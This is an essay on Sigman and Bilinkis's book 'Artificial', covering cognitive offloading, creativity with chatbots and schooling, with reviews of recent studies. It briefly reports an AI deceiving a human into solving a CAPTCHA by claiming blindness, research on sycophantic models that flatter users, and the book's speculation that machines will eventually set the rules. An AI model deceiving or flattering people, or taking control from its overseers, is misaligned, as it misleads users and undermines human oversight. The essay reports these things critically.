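# Mariano Sigman on what artificial intelligence does to human thought, creativity and education

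## The book "Artificial" and its question about what is distinctively human

Mariano Sigman is an Argentine neuroscientist who writes and lectures about how people think, decide and talk. In 2023 he and the technologist Santiago Bilinkis published *Artificial. La nueva inteligencia y el contorno de lo humano* ("Artificial: the new intelligence and the contour of the human"), a book for general readers about artificial intelligence and the people who use it. The "contour of the human" is their phrase for the boundary around what is distinctively human. They think AI forces people to redraw that boundary, and their views on mental exercise, creative work and schools depend a good deal on where they think it should be.

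Sigman came to artificial intelligence from neuroscience. He studied physics at the University of Buenos Aires, took a doctorate in neuroscience at Rockefeller University in New York, did postdoctoral work in cognitive science at the Collège de France in Paris, and then founded and directed the Integrative Neuroscience Laboratory in Buenos Aires. *Mariano Sigman*, a profile by his speaking agency, Thinking Heads, credits him with more than 150 publications and with popular books on the mind, the power of words and friendship. His research covers decisions, language and education. A year before *Artificial* came out, he talked to Martínez (2022), in *Hemos convertido tratarnos mal en un hábito*, about how the way people speak to themselves affects their mental health.

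On his personal website, Santiago Bilinkis describes himself as an economist who co-founded Officenet, an office-supplies company that he and his partners sold to the American chain Staples. He later attended Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school for people interested in fast-moving technology, and he now makes free videos about critical thinking. Neither he nor Sigman builds AI systems for a living, so they pay more attention to the people who use AI than to the technology itself.

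The book has a short prologue, eleven chapters and an epilogue. It opens with Alan Turing and the wartime code-breaking from which computing grew, then turns to Eliza, the conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. It goes on to describe neural networks, the graphics chips that made them fast and the internet that supplied them with data. Later chapters cover conversation, schools, jobs, psychology and war, and the eleventh, "Between utopia and dystopia", discusses machines that might one day improve their own code. Penguin Random House, which published the book under its Debate imprint, says it offers no oracles or predictions and compares the technology to Aladdin's lamp.

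In the book's fullest academic review, *Artificial. La nueva Inteligencia y el contorno de la humano*, Miranda Baires (2025), a scholar in El Salvador, calls it an excellent introduction, clear without being slack, and recommends it for a first approach to the subject. That seems a fair description of its ambitions. Sigman was still touring with the book two years after publication. Hay Festival's *Mariano Sigman in conversation with the José Carlos Cueto* (2025), in Cartagena, Colombia, was billed as covering both the benefits and the challenges of AI. The festival also included *Mariano Sigman en conversación con Rita Sierra*, at the University of Cartagena, and *Mariano Sigman in conversation with Claudia Aponte* (2025), held in Medellín under the heading "The new intelligence".

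A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce language; ChatGPT runs on one. During training, the program receives a stretch of text, predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. After enough repetitions, it can translate, write code and hold a conversation. Its makers then train it further on people's judgments of its answers, to make it more likely to give replies that people find useful.

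Sigman and Bilinkis write on page 68 that the quality of the prompt, the instruction or question a person gives the model, determines the value of the result. They expect writing good prompts to become a basic skill. On page 73 they add that clever phrasing isn't enough, because the model also needs information about the person's situation. They warn that these systems make things up when they don't have an answer (usually called "hallucination") and that they have no information from after their training. The second warning is now out of date, since chatbots look things up on the web.

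### From intelligence to the contour

The argument about what is distinctively human starts by comparing people with other animals. People are not especially fast, strong or tough, but their intelligence has let them govern the planet and impose themselves on everything else that lives there. According to Miranda Baires, a machine that thinks better than people do is so disturbing because intelligence is the faculty by which *Homo sapiens* defines itself.

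On page 60, "Artificial" makes a more concrete point by comparing people to pets or livestock. It says we do well to fear the arrival of someone or something that surpasses us and can decide whether we go about loose, on a lead or in a cage.

Sigman and Bilinkis argue that a machine can surpass the people who made it. On page 55 they call it a great fallacy to think that it can't because people designed it, trained it and chose what to train it on. Pupils often surpass their teachers, and a neural network can pick up features that no person can tell apart and learn things that nobody taught it.

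The comparison with a pupil doesn't prove much by itself, because a pupil already has a mind and a machine has to acquire one. The history of games is stronger evidence. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 (Miranda Baires gives the year as 2015). Its successor AlphaZero then mastered both Go and chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

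"Artificial" explains on page 27 how this is possible. People supply what the book calls the value function, the quantity the machine should maximize, which engineers would more often call the "objective" or "reward". In a game, that is winning. The machine then works out how to achieve it. People don't need to know how themselves, so the machine isn't limited to their level.

For a long time, machines showed such skill only in games and routine operations. Language models extended it to work that calls for ingenuity. In their seventh chapter, Sigman and Bilinkis observe that AI now produces images, words and ideas, many of them unforeseeable, which people had assumed only humans could do. Elsewhere they list abstraction, calculation, original ideas and conversation among the things machines can do. If machines can do all of this, intelligence alone no longer distinguishes people from them.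 People have to decide what they value and which activities they want to keep, including those that a machine does better.

*Artificial* applies this question to the job market. On page 120 it asks which activities will leave human hands, whether new jobs will make up for the ones that disappear, and what will happen to wages. It leaves open whether the result will be the ancient Greek dream of freedom from drudgery or mass unemployment with more poverty. Earlier technologies raised these questions too, but according to the book, AI is new in that it will strike at the deepest part of humanity, "in an ontological sense" (p. 123). This means that it concerns what people are as well as what they do, including what they are here for, how they want to live now, and what future they are building. The book similarly places psychology in the very essence of the human (p. 141), although a program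 was already imitating therapists in 1966.

The book raises two worries, one about power and one about purpose. A much more intelligent being could control people as they control a dog on a lead, without changing what they are. But even a harmless program could leave you wondering what you're for if it did your job better than you do. Evidence for one worry is not necessarily evidence for the other. The book's title concerns purpose, while page 60 concerns power.

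### Sigman's version in 2023

When the book had just come out, Sigman discussed the threat posed by AI in an interview that elDiario.es published on 19 October 2023. He told Martínez Ron (2023) that AI differs from earlier inventions because it has a certain autonomy. A pencil doesn't decide to write and a bomb doesn't decide to go off, he said, but an AI makes its own decisions within the framework of its programming, and people recognise something like agency in that. He added that if such a system can make copies of itself, with differences that make some copies fitter, it starts to look like a species.

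Sigman was mostly not alarmed by AI. He complained that people swing between discomfort and worship and tend to treat AI as a god, when it is still up to people to judge whether its decisions are worth anything. He would rather treat it as a tool or a muse than as an adversary. He compared it to wild country, dangerous and full of life, which a visitor can learn to enjoy. When Martínez Ron raised the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that AI has "hacked" language and could endanger democracy, Sigman agreed that it might happen and added that people have never needed AI to wreck their own principles.

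AI's autonomy does not fit perfectly with the idea that it is a tool like a pencil. A machine that makes decisions can still be called a tool if it decides within the framework of its programming, but Sigman loosened that condition later in the same conversation. Modern neural networks, he said, don't really work like programs. They hold many rules at once and weigh them against each other, much as a hungry person wants food but also knows not to take it from someone else's plate. Martínez Ron had brought up an AI that got past a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to keep bots out, by persuading a human helper that it was blind. Sigman compared it to a child, who learns to deceive before learning the consequences of deceit. If the comparison is right, somebody has to bring AI up, which no one has to do for a pencil, so "tool" is a poor word for it.

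He was also reluctant to say that any task would always be reserved for people. He and Bilinkis had not used ChatGPT to write *Artificial*, and he thought no AI could yet have written it. But he saw no barrier in principle and thought it was a matter of time, though he couldn't say whether it would take two years, five or ten. He would even accept an artificial version of his dead grandfather's voice telling the old stories, but he wouldn't want to see an image of him, because he wouldn't find it believable.

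Martínez Ron told Sigman that, according to the book, humanity's days as the most intelligent species on the planet seemed to be numbered. Sigman agreed that those days would end, but said that they were not necessarily few.

Machines improved quickly at mathematics after that. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad is a contest for pre-university students, a few of whom still scored higher than the models, but its problems require written proofs, the kind of abstract reasoning on which humans have prided themselves.

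### Does being surpassed change what is human?

If a machine does some task better than any person alive, nothing about people has changed, on the face of it. Horses outran us long before there were cars, and nobody concluded that running had stopped being a human activity. Losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997 did not make the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, any less of a person, and people went on playing chess.

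The argument goes wrong in how it defines humans. Defining them as "the most intelligent species" fails as soon as something more intelligent exists. It is better to define them by what they have, as "a species that reasons, argues and wonders how to live", because that stays true however clever machines become. Rank was always the worse definition. Most people lose at chess to a cheap laptop, and a small child or a person with dementia loses at nearly everything, yet they are all human. A better machine makes human abilities less rare, but that does not by itself change what people are. The loss of rarity does matter a great deal for wages and pride. It also matters for prices, and Penguin Random House advertises the book with the question of whether things made by people will become more valuable.

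Sigman concedes much of this in his reading of the Deep Blue match. He told Martínez Ron that he had always seen the result as a victory of humanity over humanity, though many people saw it as a defeat for humanity. In his view, the human ability to abstract and to build computers had beaten the human ability to reason with an unaided brain. On this view, what is distinctively human includes making a machine that plays chess well, so playing chess well never marked its boundary.

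The idea that a machine's win is a victory of humanity over humanity is attractive, and it suits Deep Blue, because IBM's engineers and the grandmasters who advised them had put a lot of chess knowledge into the machine by hand. It suits AlphaZero less well, because AlphaZero got its knowledge from its own games. Sigman could reply, as on page 27, that people still choose the goal. But the last chapter makes that reply hard to rely on, and a victory of humanity over humanity is an odd name for the future it describes. He and Bilinkis write there that machines may follow human directives in their "childhood", but that the most intelligent species sets the rules, and that one day this will surely be the machines.

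The book has a better reply, which returns to the example of running. People's legs changed because they rode in cars instead of walking, not because horses and cars were faster than they were. Bilinkis has used this comparison. In the podcast episode *Santiago Bilinkis — Artificial Intelligence*, Robinson introduces him with the question of whether AI will be like the car, which encourages people to sit still, or like a "cognitive bicycle", which takes them further while they pedal. *Artificial* calls the sitting still cognitive sedentarism.

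So being surpassed changes people only indirectly. It lowers the price of a skill, which gives people a reason to hand the task over, and they then stop using the skill. If this happens to enough skills, including those people need to judge a machine's output, then something about human beings has changed. This also explains why "Artificial" talks about deciding, since people can choose whether to go on doing chess and algebra even though they can't choose whether a machine will outdo them.

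The drawback of the reply is that "ontological" starts to seem too strong a word. The reply leaves a claim about habit, which psychologists can test by letting people use the tool for a while, taking it away, and seeing what they can still do.

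## What people lose when they hand thinking to a machine

In *Artificial* (p. 104), Sigman and Bilinkis use the term cognitive sedentarism (*sedentarismo cognitivo*) for the loss of mental abilities that people stop exercising because a machine does the work. The process reinforces itself, as when someone lets a program write a difficult email, likes the result, and does the same with the next one. After a year she has written hardly any difficult emails herself, so writing one is slower and more unpleasant than it used to be, and she has a good reason to ask the program again.

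The first step, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, is harmless in itself. It means using something outside the head, such as a notebook or a chatbot, to reduce mental effort. Tomé (2026) points out in *El cerebro en la encrucijada* that this saves energy, and that the brain uses about a fifth of the body's supply. People have long offloaded work onto writing, abacuses and maps. Pastorino (2024), a philosopher at the Catholic University of Uruguay, worries in *Sedentarismo intelectual y crisis educativa en tiempos de Inteligencia Artificial* that people will become unable to write a shopping list, though writing a list is also a form of offloading, since it saves having to remember what to buy.

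Offloading becomes sedentarism only if the person then practises less, her ability weakens, and she comes to depend on the tool. It is easy to show that people offload work onto AI, but much harder to show that they lose anything by it.

### The comparison with physical inactivity

Bilinkis explained the idea to Robinson by pointing to what sitting still does to weight, cholesterol and the heart. He credited Sigman, a keen cyclist, with the idea of the cognitive bicycle.

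Muscles and skills both need use. In both cases, the comfort of avoiding effort is immediate, while the harm builds up over years, in amounts too small to notice on any one day. Just as people whose jobs no longer tire them go to the gym, people whose jobs no longer make them write could write for practice. Pastorino says trainers can talk about sacrifice and effort, but a teacher who did so would look like a dinosaur.

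The comparison with physical exercise is weaker on how widely the benefits spread. Someone who takes up running gets a stronger heart, which also helps with swimming and climbing stairs. Mental practice carries over much less. For example, learning chess mostly makes people better at chess. Giving up map-reading therefore probably won't make anyone worse at algebra, but a daily puzzle also won't make up for a year without writing the way a daily run can make up for a desk job.

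Unlike a passenger, whose legs do nothing, a person using a chatbot also usually still has something to think about, even if it is only whether the answer is any good. Whether this thinking is enough exercise depends on which abilities it uses.

### Four abilities to keep, and a test for the rest

Sigman and Bilinkis don't want to save every skill, but on page 105 they name four abilities as vital to thought: concentration, reading, good use of language, and logical and mathematical thinking. Other thinking depends on these. Someone who can't concentrate, read closely and follow an argument can't learn law or weigh up a medical treatment. On the same page they worry that schools will stop teaching people to spend three hours working to solve a hard problem.

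They also argue, as Miranda Baires reports it, that these abilities give people autonomy in many areas of thought, and that it makes sense to keep them when the future is so uncertain.

This gives a test for what to delegate. People can let an ability go if little else depends on it, but they should keep it if losing it would weaken their thinking in general or leave them unable to think for themselves or judge a machine's answers.

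Bilinkis considers the ability to light a fire with sticks and stones "well lost", because we will never run out of matches. He thinks so even though he and Sigman imagined that modern people dropped 10,000 years into the past would last about a week, or perhaps only one night in winter. He does not think the same about writing or critical thought.

The test is harder to apply to arithmetic, since mathematical thinking is on the list and most people happily leave long division to a calculator. The answer is probably that long division is only a procedure. The person with the calculator still has to do the mathematical thinking, such as knowing that the problem calls for division and noticing when the result is ten times too big.

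In Miranda Baires's summary, people should not leave the vital abilities *entirely* to technology. You could therefore delegate some of your reports as long as you wrote others yourself, but the summary does not specify how many you would need to write.

Memory is not among the four, and Sigman has said little about how AI affects it. When he spoke to Martínez Ron in 2023, he recommended AI as a sparring partner for ideas and didn't mention any damage to memory or attention. His view on attention is the one he shares with Bilinkis about concentration.

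Leaving memory out is odd. Pastorino insists that memory is also a competence and that intelligence is impossible without it. He seems to be right by the book's own test. People who know nothing about a subject struggle to follow a text about it, and you can't spot a wrong figure unless you remember roughly what it should be.

### What happens in a single report

Suppose a council employee is writing a report on whether to keep a bus route. She has to recall what she knows, read the documents, put the points in order, find the words and check the result. A chatbot can help with each step, but each time she leaves a different ability unused.

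She would normally begin by recalling why the council nearly closed the route three years ago and who objected. If she asks the chatbot instead, she doesn't exercise her memory. She would then spend most of a morning reading a forty-page passenger survey. If she reads only a two-minute summary, she loses practice in reading and concentrating.

A writer does most of her reasoning while ordering the material. If she is writing about whether to close a bus route, for example, she has to decide whether the fall in passengers is a reason to close it or a result of having cut the evening buses. If a chatbot makes the outline, that question is settled before she has thought about it, and she doesn't use her logical thinking. If the chatbot also writes the sentences, she doesn't use her command of language either. She may lose some reasoning here as well, since people often discover that they don't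 understand something when they try to write it down.

That leaves checking, which most people would say they still do themselves. It can use all four abilities. If the draft says that 900 weekly passengers fell by 12% to 729, she needs enough arithmetic to see that it should be 792. But she also needs to have done the earlier steps. If she hasn't read the survey, she can't know that it took place during the school holidays and that the summary left this out. She can check the grammar and the sums and still approve a report whose main conclusion is wrong.

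It therefore matters when she turns to the chatbot. She practises everything by writing the draft herself and then asking for objections, but very little by looking over a draft the chatbot wrote, though the two reports may be equally good.

### What studies of adults have found

The reports may be equally good, so their quality can't show whether she has lost anything. Assisted performance is how well someone does a task with the tool, and learning is what they can later do without it. A study of cognitive sedentarism has to measure learning. Most research on adults so far has instead measured how hard people think while using the tool.

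In the best-known experiment, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. The participants were aged 18 to 39 and came from Boston-area universities, according to PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing*. The researchers recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through the scalp, and estimated how strongly the signals at different places were connected.

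The connections were strongest overall in the people who wrote unaided, weaker in those with a search engine and weakest in those with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting what they had written minutes earlier. Some months into the study, 18 of the participants returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT still showed weaker brain connections when they wrote without it. Kosmyna and colleagues call the effect "cognitive debt".

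You would expect much of this from any tool that saves effort. If a friend wrote your essay, you couldn't quote from it either. That wouldn't mean your memory had got worse, because you never composed the sentences.

Only the fourth session provides any evidence about effects that outlast the tool, and it is the weakest part of the study. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their comment on the MIT paper, calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants, and the fourth session had 18. People also wrote on topics they had already written about, and no comparison group repeated a topic with the same tool, so practice could explain some of the differences. The MIT paper also contradicts itself on which group quoted its essays more accurately in that session. According to the results section, it was the former ChatGPT users, but according to the discussion, it was the people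 who had just started using ChatGPT.

Stanković and colleagues raise another objection that seems to me at least as serious. The people who used a search engine quoted from their own essays as well as those who had no help. If handing work to a tool builds up a debt, the search engine group should have shown some sign of it too. Stanković and colleagues think the results reflect differences in attention during the task rather than in the ability to learn.

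Kosmyna and colleagues are fairly cautious. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they list limits that include the small local sample and the use of a single AI product, and they ask for longer studies of memory and writing. Some readers have been less careful. Tomé takes the experiment to mean that the capacity to reason declines, and cites the critique by Stanković and colleagues in support. *Sedentarismo mental* (2026), an article in the Argentine newspaper El Día, is more accurate in saying that the experiment doesn't show that AI makes people less intelligent.

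A simpler experiment supports the finding about effort. In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, Georgiou (2025) randomly assigned students to write an argumentative text with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a questionnaire about mental effort, attention and depth of thought. The ChatGPT group scored lower. This result makes it more believable that people think less hard while ChatGPT is helping them, but the students answered the questionnaire right after the task, so it didn't measure what they could do a month later.

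The main evidence on workers is a survey of 319 people in a wide range of office and professional jobs, reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). All of them used AI tools at least once a week (Campus Technology, *Study*, 2025). They described 936 tasks they had done with AI, and said whether they had thought critically about each one and whether AI had made the thinking easier or harder.

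People who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and people who trusted their own skills more reported more. Many also said that, like the council employee who only looks over her draft, they spent less effort on finding information and producing text, and more on checking the AI's answers and fitting them into their work.

Lee and colleagues connect this with a problem in automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described long before chatbots. A machine that takes over the routine cases leaves the exceptions to a person who no longer gets the practice that the routine cases provided. The result about self-confidence also fits the book's prediction. If people check less as they become less sure of their own skills, then losing skill would make them more dependent.

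The survey can't show that this happens, though. Lee and colleagues surveyed people only once, relied on their memories of their own thinking, and didn't test their skills. Some people may always have been cautious, and so trust AI less and check everything more. It is also sensible to think less about a task when little depends on it.

One hint of a lasting effect comes from a much larger set of data. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their own use of AI, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, learners spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they later did worse in supervised tests of what they had retained. This is much closer to the harm described in the book than a brain recording is, but it concerns people who were still learning the material.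 The book's claim about adults is mostly about people who did something for fifteen years and then stopped, and they are in a different position from people who never learned to do it.

To test that claim, researchers would have to measure how well experienced adults write or reason, randomly assign some of them to use AI for many months, then take it away and measure everyone again. It would also help to measure how quickly any lost skill came back, since a month of rustiness is much less alarming than a permanent loss. None of these studies did this. They provide good evidence that people put in less effort while using AI, but how much ability adults lose remains uncertain.

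### The same fear about writing and calculators

People had similar worries about earlier tools. Lee and colleagues mention that Socrates objected to writing, Trithemius to printing, and arithmetic teachers to calculators. Even if those fears were wrong, the worry about AI may not be.

But people did lose something each time. Few people can now recite a long poem from memory, and Robinson admitted to Bilinkis that he no longer knows how to do long division. He wasn't worried, because he thinks people gained more than they lost. Writing let people create stories and arguments that nobody could have composed and passed on by word of mouth. He hopes that people who leave some of their reasoning to AI will similarly go on to reason about harder things.

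The research on memory is less alarming than the phrase "digital amnesia" suggests. Tomé describes a 2011 experiment in which Betsy Sparrow and her colleagues found that people remembered where they had saved information on a computer better than the information itself. That may be a sensible use of memory. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed the research on digital amnesia before their survey, call the evidence largely inconclusive.

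Bilinkis agreed that Robinson's hopeful outcome was possible, but thought it more likely that people would rely too much on the easy solution. From his window in Buenos Aires, he said, he could see cars going by but not a single bicycle. He expected people's vocabulary to shrink and their thoughts to become cruder, above all among children who grow up poor, though he didn't expect people to stop writing altogether. To illustrate this, he guessed that an average adult knows about 5,000 words and that some poor Argentine children know 200. Both figures are surely far too low, and Robinson doubted the one for children, but Bilinkis's worry doesn't depend on them.

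The book answers the objection by distinguishing the abilities people can do without from those they can't. This answer is stronger than it may look. Writing relieved people of a good deal of memorizing, which isn't on the book's list of vital abilities, and calculators took over procedures that make up a small part of one item on it. A chatbot can read the documents, make the argument and write the sentences, all so fast that nobody has to concentrate for long. Because that covers all four vital abilities, the good outcome with calculators is weak evidence of what will happen this time.

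Diego Fernández Slezak, who directs an applied AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, told El Día that losing some abilities may make room for new ones. That is true of some abilities, but the new skill of supervising ten machine-written reports still requires the old skill of recognizing a bad argument. His own example is satellite navigation, which saves people from learning the streets, and he advises deciding consciously when to use it. But people seldom make such decisions, just as hardly anyone decided to stop remembering telephone numbers.

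## Creativity and the use of AI as a conversation partner

Sigman is most hopeful about AI when he talks about creative work, where he wants people to treat it as a tool or a muse. Martínez Ron told him that pictures and films made with AI often look like dreams, and asked whether we were creating a mind that could dream for us. Sigman answered that it can also give form to our own dreams, which he called the key idea. He said AI lets people get to places they couldn't reach before. The plainest example is someone who can picture a scene but can't draw it. Sigman had recently shown his mother how AI worked, and her reaction reminded him of the day she first took him to see the sea.

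Sigman and Bilinkis also see AI as a source of ideas. According to Miranda Baires, they say language models find connections between seemingly unrelated approaches and offer comparisons that people would struggle to come up with.

A muse supplies an idea for the person to carry out, while a tool that gives form to dreams carries out an idea the person already has. Sigman doesn't separate these two roles, but experiments suggest that he should.

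### Authorship and the cathedral of Chartres

When Martínez Ron asked whether art made by machines would force us to rethink creativity, Sigman replied that all human creativity stands on the shoulders of giants. He mentioned *F for Fake*, Orson Welles's 1973 film about an art forger and the question of who the author of a work is. Then he asked who built the cathedral of Chartres, and whether the person who laid the last stone was its author.

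Chartres Cathedral shows that a work can have many makers and no clear author without being any worse for it. In the film, Welles dwells on the fact that nobody signed it. But a person who types one sentence and receives a finished picture is less like the masons, who cut the stone themselves, than like the bishop, who wanted a cathedral and left others to work out how to build it. Hardly anyone calls the bishop its author. Someone who rejects twenty versions and rearranges the figures in the next one has a better claim to authorship. Authorship seems to come in degrees, depending on how many of the decisions a person made, so it matters how people use AI as well as whether they use it.

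### How to argue with a chatbot

Sigman recommends talking to ChatGPT the way Socrates talked to people, because anyone who wants to think something through needs someone to talk to. Martínez Ron objected that ChatGPT sometimes produces nonsense. Sigman said it is not a source of truth and users need to know what it can and can't offer. He readily accepted the term "sparring partner" for it. Arguing with it may help people find the right questions or come across an idea they later adopt.

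In practice, you would state an idea, ask for objections, answer them, and decide whether to keep or drop each one. Suppose a writer is planning a story about a widow who receives letters that her husband wrote before he died and left with a neighbour to post. The writer describes the plot to a chatbot and asks for the three most serious objections. The chatbot replies that readers will guess the neighbour's part too early, that the widow would notice the local postmark, and that the film *P.S. I Love You* has much the same premise.

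She drops the first objection, because she never meant the story to be a mystery. She accepts the second and solves it by making the neighbour a postman, who can deliver the letters himself. She has to check the third, since chatbots sometimes invent films, and it turns out to be right. While trying to answer it, she thinks of a better story, which the chatbot didn't suggest, in which the husband wrote only one letter and the postman, who couldn't bear to watch the widow wait for another, wrote the rest.

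A writer needs to trust a chatbot less when it raises objections than when it supplies facts. She can't tell that a date is wrong by looking at it, but she can usually see when an objection to her plot is silly. A chatbot can therefore still be a useful conversation partner even if it talks nonsense.

If she had asked for a finished story, she would have had one in about a minute, and it might have been good. But the choice of who wrote the letters would have come from the model, much as the argument did for the council employee who let it make her outline. The story would have been hers only in the sense that she commissioned it, as the bishop did Chartres.

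Like Sigman, Sarkar (2025) wants AI to make people think. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, he argues for tools that help people understand a job as well as get it done. Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher, also worked on the survey about critical thinking at work.

### Better ideas that resemble each other

In an experiment Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, readers judged stories more creative when the writers got ideas from a language model, but those stories were also more alike. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports that the least creative writers gained most. This supports Sigman's claim that AI takes people to places they couldn't reach on their own. But AI also leads many people to similar ideas. In a toy-design task described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, meaning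 that they didn't overlap with another idea in the set, compared with all of the ideas people had without it.

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested something close to Sigman's advice. They asked 486 people in Britain to think of new uses for car equipment such as cameras, sensors and speakers. One group worked alone, and four others used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Of these four, one had the model rewrite a first idea of at most ten words, one received suggestions, one received facts and analogies followed by questions, and one chatted with it freely.

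Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated each idea for originality and usefulness. To measure diversity, the researchers turned each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how far it lay from the average of the other ideas in its group.

| How people worked | Quality | Diversity | Feeling of ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
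| AI rewrote their idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| AI asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| AI made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Rewriting produced the best ideas on average, but also the most similar ones. In a sample of the conversations, 90% of the people in that group accepted the new version more or less unchanged. Questions also improved quality, by about a third of a standard deviation over working alone, and the final ideas were more varied than the ones the same people had started with. One participant began with the idea of using car cameras for video calls, then learned from the model that the cameras could work in low light and infrared, and developed the idea into a system for detecting threats.

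That is encouraging for Sigman, but the free-chat group's results are a problem for him. People in this group could use AI as any ChatGPT user can, including to ask for objections. Their ideas were still no better than those of people without AI, and they felt the least ownership of what they produced. So having a sparring partner available isn't enough. The questions also saved no effort compared with working alone, so people who use AI to save effort have little reason to ask for such questions.

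Maier and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 640 people thought of products for students. Questions again raised quality and led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite did. But this time free chat produced even more varied ideas, so the benefit for diversity is less certain than the benefit for quality. A question is also gentler than an objection, and neither experiment tested what people could do later without the model.

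Sameness is likely to become a bigger problem as more people use AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that AI help improves individual work but makes the whole collection less diverse as more people adopt it. Longer conversations seem to help. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that writers gradually moved away from the AI's first suggestions and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

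The timing of AI's help also matters. According to *One Tool, One Taste?*, work becomes more alike when AI helps to find the idea, but largely doesn't when people find the idea and AI refines it. Using AI as a muse is therefore riskier than using it to give form to one's own ideas. The rewriting group doesn't necessarily contradict this, because although its members started with an idea of their own, their ten words left nearly everything else to the model.

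### Flattery and the wording of a prompt

A conversation partner who always agrees with you is no use, and chatbots have a reputation for flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

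Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The study covered personal quarrels, but writers are attached to their plots too, and a writer who is pleased with a conversation can't conclude that it tested her ideas.

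Many newer models resist leading questions but still go along with a preference the user states plainly. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 everyday decisions to 106 models, some of them released in the autumn of 2026. Each decision had two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat, and the models could answer only yes or no. When asked "Luna is the better choice, right?", many newer models agreed less often than when asked a neutral question. When the user first said that she had settled on Luna, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Changing "right?" to "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points. Parikh concludes that the newer models are reacting to the form of the question, since they accept the same preference when it is stated plainly.

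Wording therefore still matters in 2026, as Sigman and Bilinkis expected, but their advice to give the model plenty of information needs an exception. The writer should tell the model her plot, her readers and the length she has in mind, but not how much she likes the plot.

She should probably also ask for objections instead of an opinion. Parikh tested only yes-or-no questions, but a model can't easily answer a request for objections by agreeing. It will, however, produce as many objections as it's asked for, even to *Hamlet*, so they don't show whether the plot is bad, and she has to judge each one herself.

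The prediction that writing prompts would become a basic skill looks weaker. In the car experiment, GPT-4.1 was more helpful when the researchers had instructed it to ask questions than when people chatted with it freely. The participants benefited from those instructions without learning anything about prompts. Chatbot companies could give their models similar instructions for everyone, though the popularity of the flattering model gives them a reason not to.

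### Could AI write the book now?

In 2023, Sigman guessed that AI would be able to write a book like *Artificial* in two, five or ten years. He imagined giving a model all the information and getting back a book with his ideas and in his style. He added that people might one day ask AI to make the film they want to see.

Three years later, length is no longer the obstacle, since current models can write a manuscript as long as *Artificial*. Explaining familiar material clearly to general readers is also one of the things they do best. They can surely write a competent introduction to AI, so the two-year guess was not far off. It is harder to say whether the result would be as good as *Artificial*. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving a model two authors' notes and asking readers to compare its book with theirs.

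Writers and researchers have meanwhile moved closer to what Sigman described. Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's main literary awards, in January 2024 and then said that about 5% of her novel came word for word from AI. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) studies the opposite arrangement, in which AI does most of the writing, and what changes when a person steps in at different stages.

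Sigman's test is easier than it sounds, because the person still supplies the ideas. He and Bilinkis could argue with each other, and Penguin Random House describes their book as a conversation. A model could have saved them months of writing, but only after they had finished arguing out their ideas.

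## What schools should keep, and what they should change

Sigman and Bilinkis learned to argue and write long before a machine could do either for them, but a twelve-year-old is still learning both. Miranda Baires says the title of the two men's chapter on schools, "Terremoto educativo" ("educational earthquake"), reflects the size of the changes they expect in teaching.

Homework shows why they expect so much. A teacher who sets an essay on the causes of a war wants the pupil to do the reading and thinking, and doesn't need the essay itself. Until ChatGPT came out in 2022, a decent essay was fairly good evidence that the pupil had done both. Pastorino points out that AI can now do many traditional assignments undetectably, from primary school to postgraduate courses, and that schools can't ignore that this happens daily. But he thinks the trouble started earlier, when pupils studied from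 other people's summaries or a YouTube video and then sat tests that only required them to repeat things.

On page 105, Sigman and Bilinkis also criticise a trend older than AI, in which school reformers treat pupils and parents as customers. Lessons then have to be fun, colourful and original, and teachers have to show at every step that what they teach is immediately useful. This is why Sigman and Bilinkis fear that schools will give up on long, hard problems. A chatbot suits pupils who are treated as customers, because it gives them an essay without the boring work.

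### Choosing what to protect

Their answer is that schools should choose which abilities to protect, above all the four vital ones, and which to leave to machines.

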